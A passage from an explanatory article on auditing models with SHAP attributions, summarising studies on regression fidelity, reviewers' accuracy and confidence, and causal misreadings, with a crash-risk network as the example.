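4. List each column's SHAP importance next to its coefficient β, with a confidence interval and a p-value. The standard errors are of a type called HC3, which allows the size of the regression's errors to vary between records.
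5. Report the regression's fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the predictions that it reproduces, and how much the coefficients change when the regression is refitted on resampled records.

A feature can rank high in importance without shifting predictions in one consistent direction. Suppose the crash network predicts more severe injuries for both very young and very old drivers. Driver age then ranks high, but its coefficient can be close to zero with an interval that includes zero. In that case, it would be misleading to write that predicted risk simply rises with age.

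Kim and colleagues first tested the table on simulated data with known roles for each column. The signs of the two truly linear columns were correct in all 100 repetitions. About 56 percent of the columns that SHAP selected had no clear direction, and the regression wrongly gave a strong direction to about 7 percent of the columns that had none. They then trained random forests on seven public datasets, with these results for four of them:

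| Dataset | Top columns whose interval includes zero | Fidelity | Stability of coefficients (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Cycle Power Plant | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Airfoil Self-Noise | 0% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Bike Sharing | 36% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| California Housing | 12% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The regression fits the California Housing model fairly well, but its coefficients change a lot between resamples, probably because several columns are correlated. In a separate test with generated outcomes, the intervals for this dataset contained the target coefficient only 75 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent for the other six datasets.

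The intervals understate the uncertainty for an audit. Kim and colleagues note that the intervals don't account for the use of SHAP to choose the columns. They also reflect only the uncertainty from sampling records, so an auditor can make them very narrow by running the network on more records, even if the next retraining would reverse a sign. The tests all used regression tasks, so fitting the table to the crash network's log-odds would be a reasonable but untested extension.

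### What 3,735 case reviews showed

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested their eight Shapley definitions with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases from five datasets on health, credit, income and fraud. For each case, participants saw the features, the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short texts such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

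The table gives odds ratios. A value above 1 means better odds than with no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and better odds than with the average explanation for clarity.

| Definition of absence | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each absent column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Columns set to their mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
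| Columns set to zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactual rows | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background rows with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No SHAP definition reliably changed reviewers' accuracy. A moderate benefit remains possible, because the 95 percent interval for the highest accuracy ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Reviewers' confidence rose most with conditional values, counterfactual rows and mean baselines, although their accuracy did not reliably improve. Marginal values, the usual default for an audit, raised confidence only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

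Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predicted people's ratings of the explanations for clarity and confidence, but they did not test the scores against accuracy. No score was positively associated with either rating, and confidence was lower for explanations that concentrated credit on a few columns. Setting columns to zero gave the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. Using background rows with chosen outputs gave the best insertion score, but participants often found those explanations confusing too.

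Benchmark scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a definition. An auditor should choose the definition that fits the audit's question and use fidelity tests only to find errors in the calculation. If reviewers will use the explanations to decide cases, the developer should test the explanations with those reviewers and measure both how often they decide correctly and how satisfied they are.

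Estimation error may have affected these results. To save time, the study used a neural network to predict the attributions instead of computing them for each case. The network's top column matched that of a long Kernel SHAP run 80 percent of the time for marginal values, but only 63 percent for conditional values. The participants were judging cases rather than auditing a model, so the study doesn't show whether SHAP helps an auditor find a leaking column. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) offers some indirect support for that use. Its two experiments found no significant benefit for people processing alerts, but large SHAP values drew their attention to feature values they otherwise ignored.

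### Why readers take attributions as causes

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, argue that the form of a feature explanation can lead readers to take it as causal. A list of features next to a prediction reads as "because X = x, therefore Y = y", which is how people state causes. In their example, SHAP shows that being over 56 raised a model's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. This is true of the model, but a reader can easily conclude that age itself keeps people out of work.

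The researchers tested part of this argument at a public employment agency, where counsellors rated each candidate's risk after seeing a model's assessment. Counsellors at three of the six job centres also saw the six features with the largest SHAP values. The researchers found the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' own ratings, such as age and receiving a social integration subsidy. They treated these features as the causes the counsellors believed in.

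They then compared cases where at least four of these features were among SHAP's top six with cases where none were. The gap in confidence between the two groups was 0.28 points larger on a five-point scale at the centres that showed SHAP than at those that did not. When the comparison group included cases with up to two matching features, the effect shrank to 0.03 points. The significance test drew individual cases at random although the researchers had assigned whole centres, so it probably overstates the certainty. The result suggests that explanations make people more confident when the explanations match their existing beliefs. The study did not measure whether the counsellors took the SHAP values as causes.

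*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) gives similar indirect evidence. In the study, 200 people saw explanations of simple models and judged statements, some supported by the explanations and others not addressed by them. Feature importance was among the easiest explanations to understand, but also among the easiest to read too much into. People who misread an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

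In a trial run for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) found that participants relied on their own ideas about feature names such as "crime rate" instead of reading the SHAP or LIME chart. The researchers replaced the names with F1 to F5 for the main study, but an audit report cannot hide the feature names.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 percent mistakenly drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model. These papers typically claimed that a feature has a positive impact on the outcome, or that one feature matters more to it than another. In simulations, SHAP values often gave the wrong sign for how the outcome changes with a feature, even when the true relationship was linear and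 the features were independent. The paper recommends using SHAP to propose hypotheses and testing those separately.

### Rewriting three common claims

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published applied papers but that attributions alone do not support. The table gives an example of each for the imagined crash network, along with a version that the audit's evidence would support.

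| Misstatement | Crash version | Supported version |
|---|---|---|
| A feature caused the prediction | The 50 mph limit caused the high-risk prediction. | Compared with 1,000 random crashes from the training data, the 50 mph limit raised this crash's predicted log-odds by 0.40 (range over ten reruns: 0.37 to 0.43). |
| One more unit of the feature would change the prediction by its attribution | Each extra mph would raise the log-odds by 0.40. | Entering 55 mph instead of 50, with the other columns unchanged, raises the network's log-odds by 0.06. |
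| One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon | Speed limits matter more than lighting for injuries. | The speed limit moved this network's predictions more than lighting did, and all 20 retrained networks agreed. The audit did not estimate the effect of either on injuries. |

The first misstatement is the closest to being right, because a non-zero marginal SHAP value does show that the network responds to the column. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that when LIME highlights age in a loan decision, it points only to a possible statistical association, but that is too cautious for such a SHAP value. The misstatement is wrong because it leaves out the comparison population and lets the reader assume that the road works the same way as the network.

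Checking the second claim takes two runs of the network, and checking the third takes a study designed to estimate effects. Chart titles need the same care, so "Columns that moved the network's predictions most" is safer than "Risk factors for severe injury".
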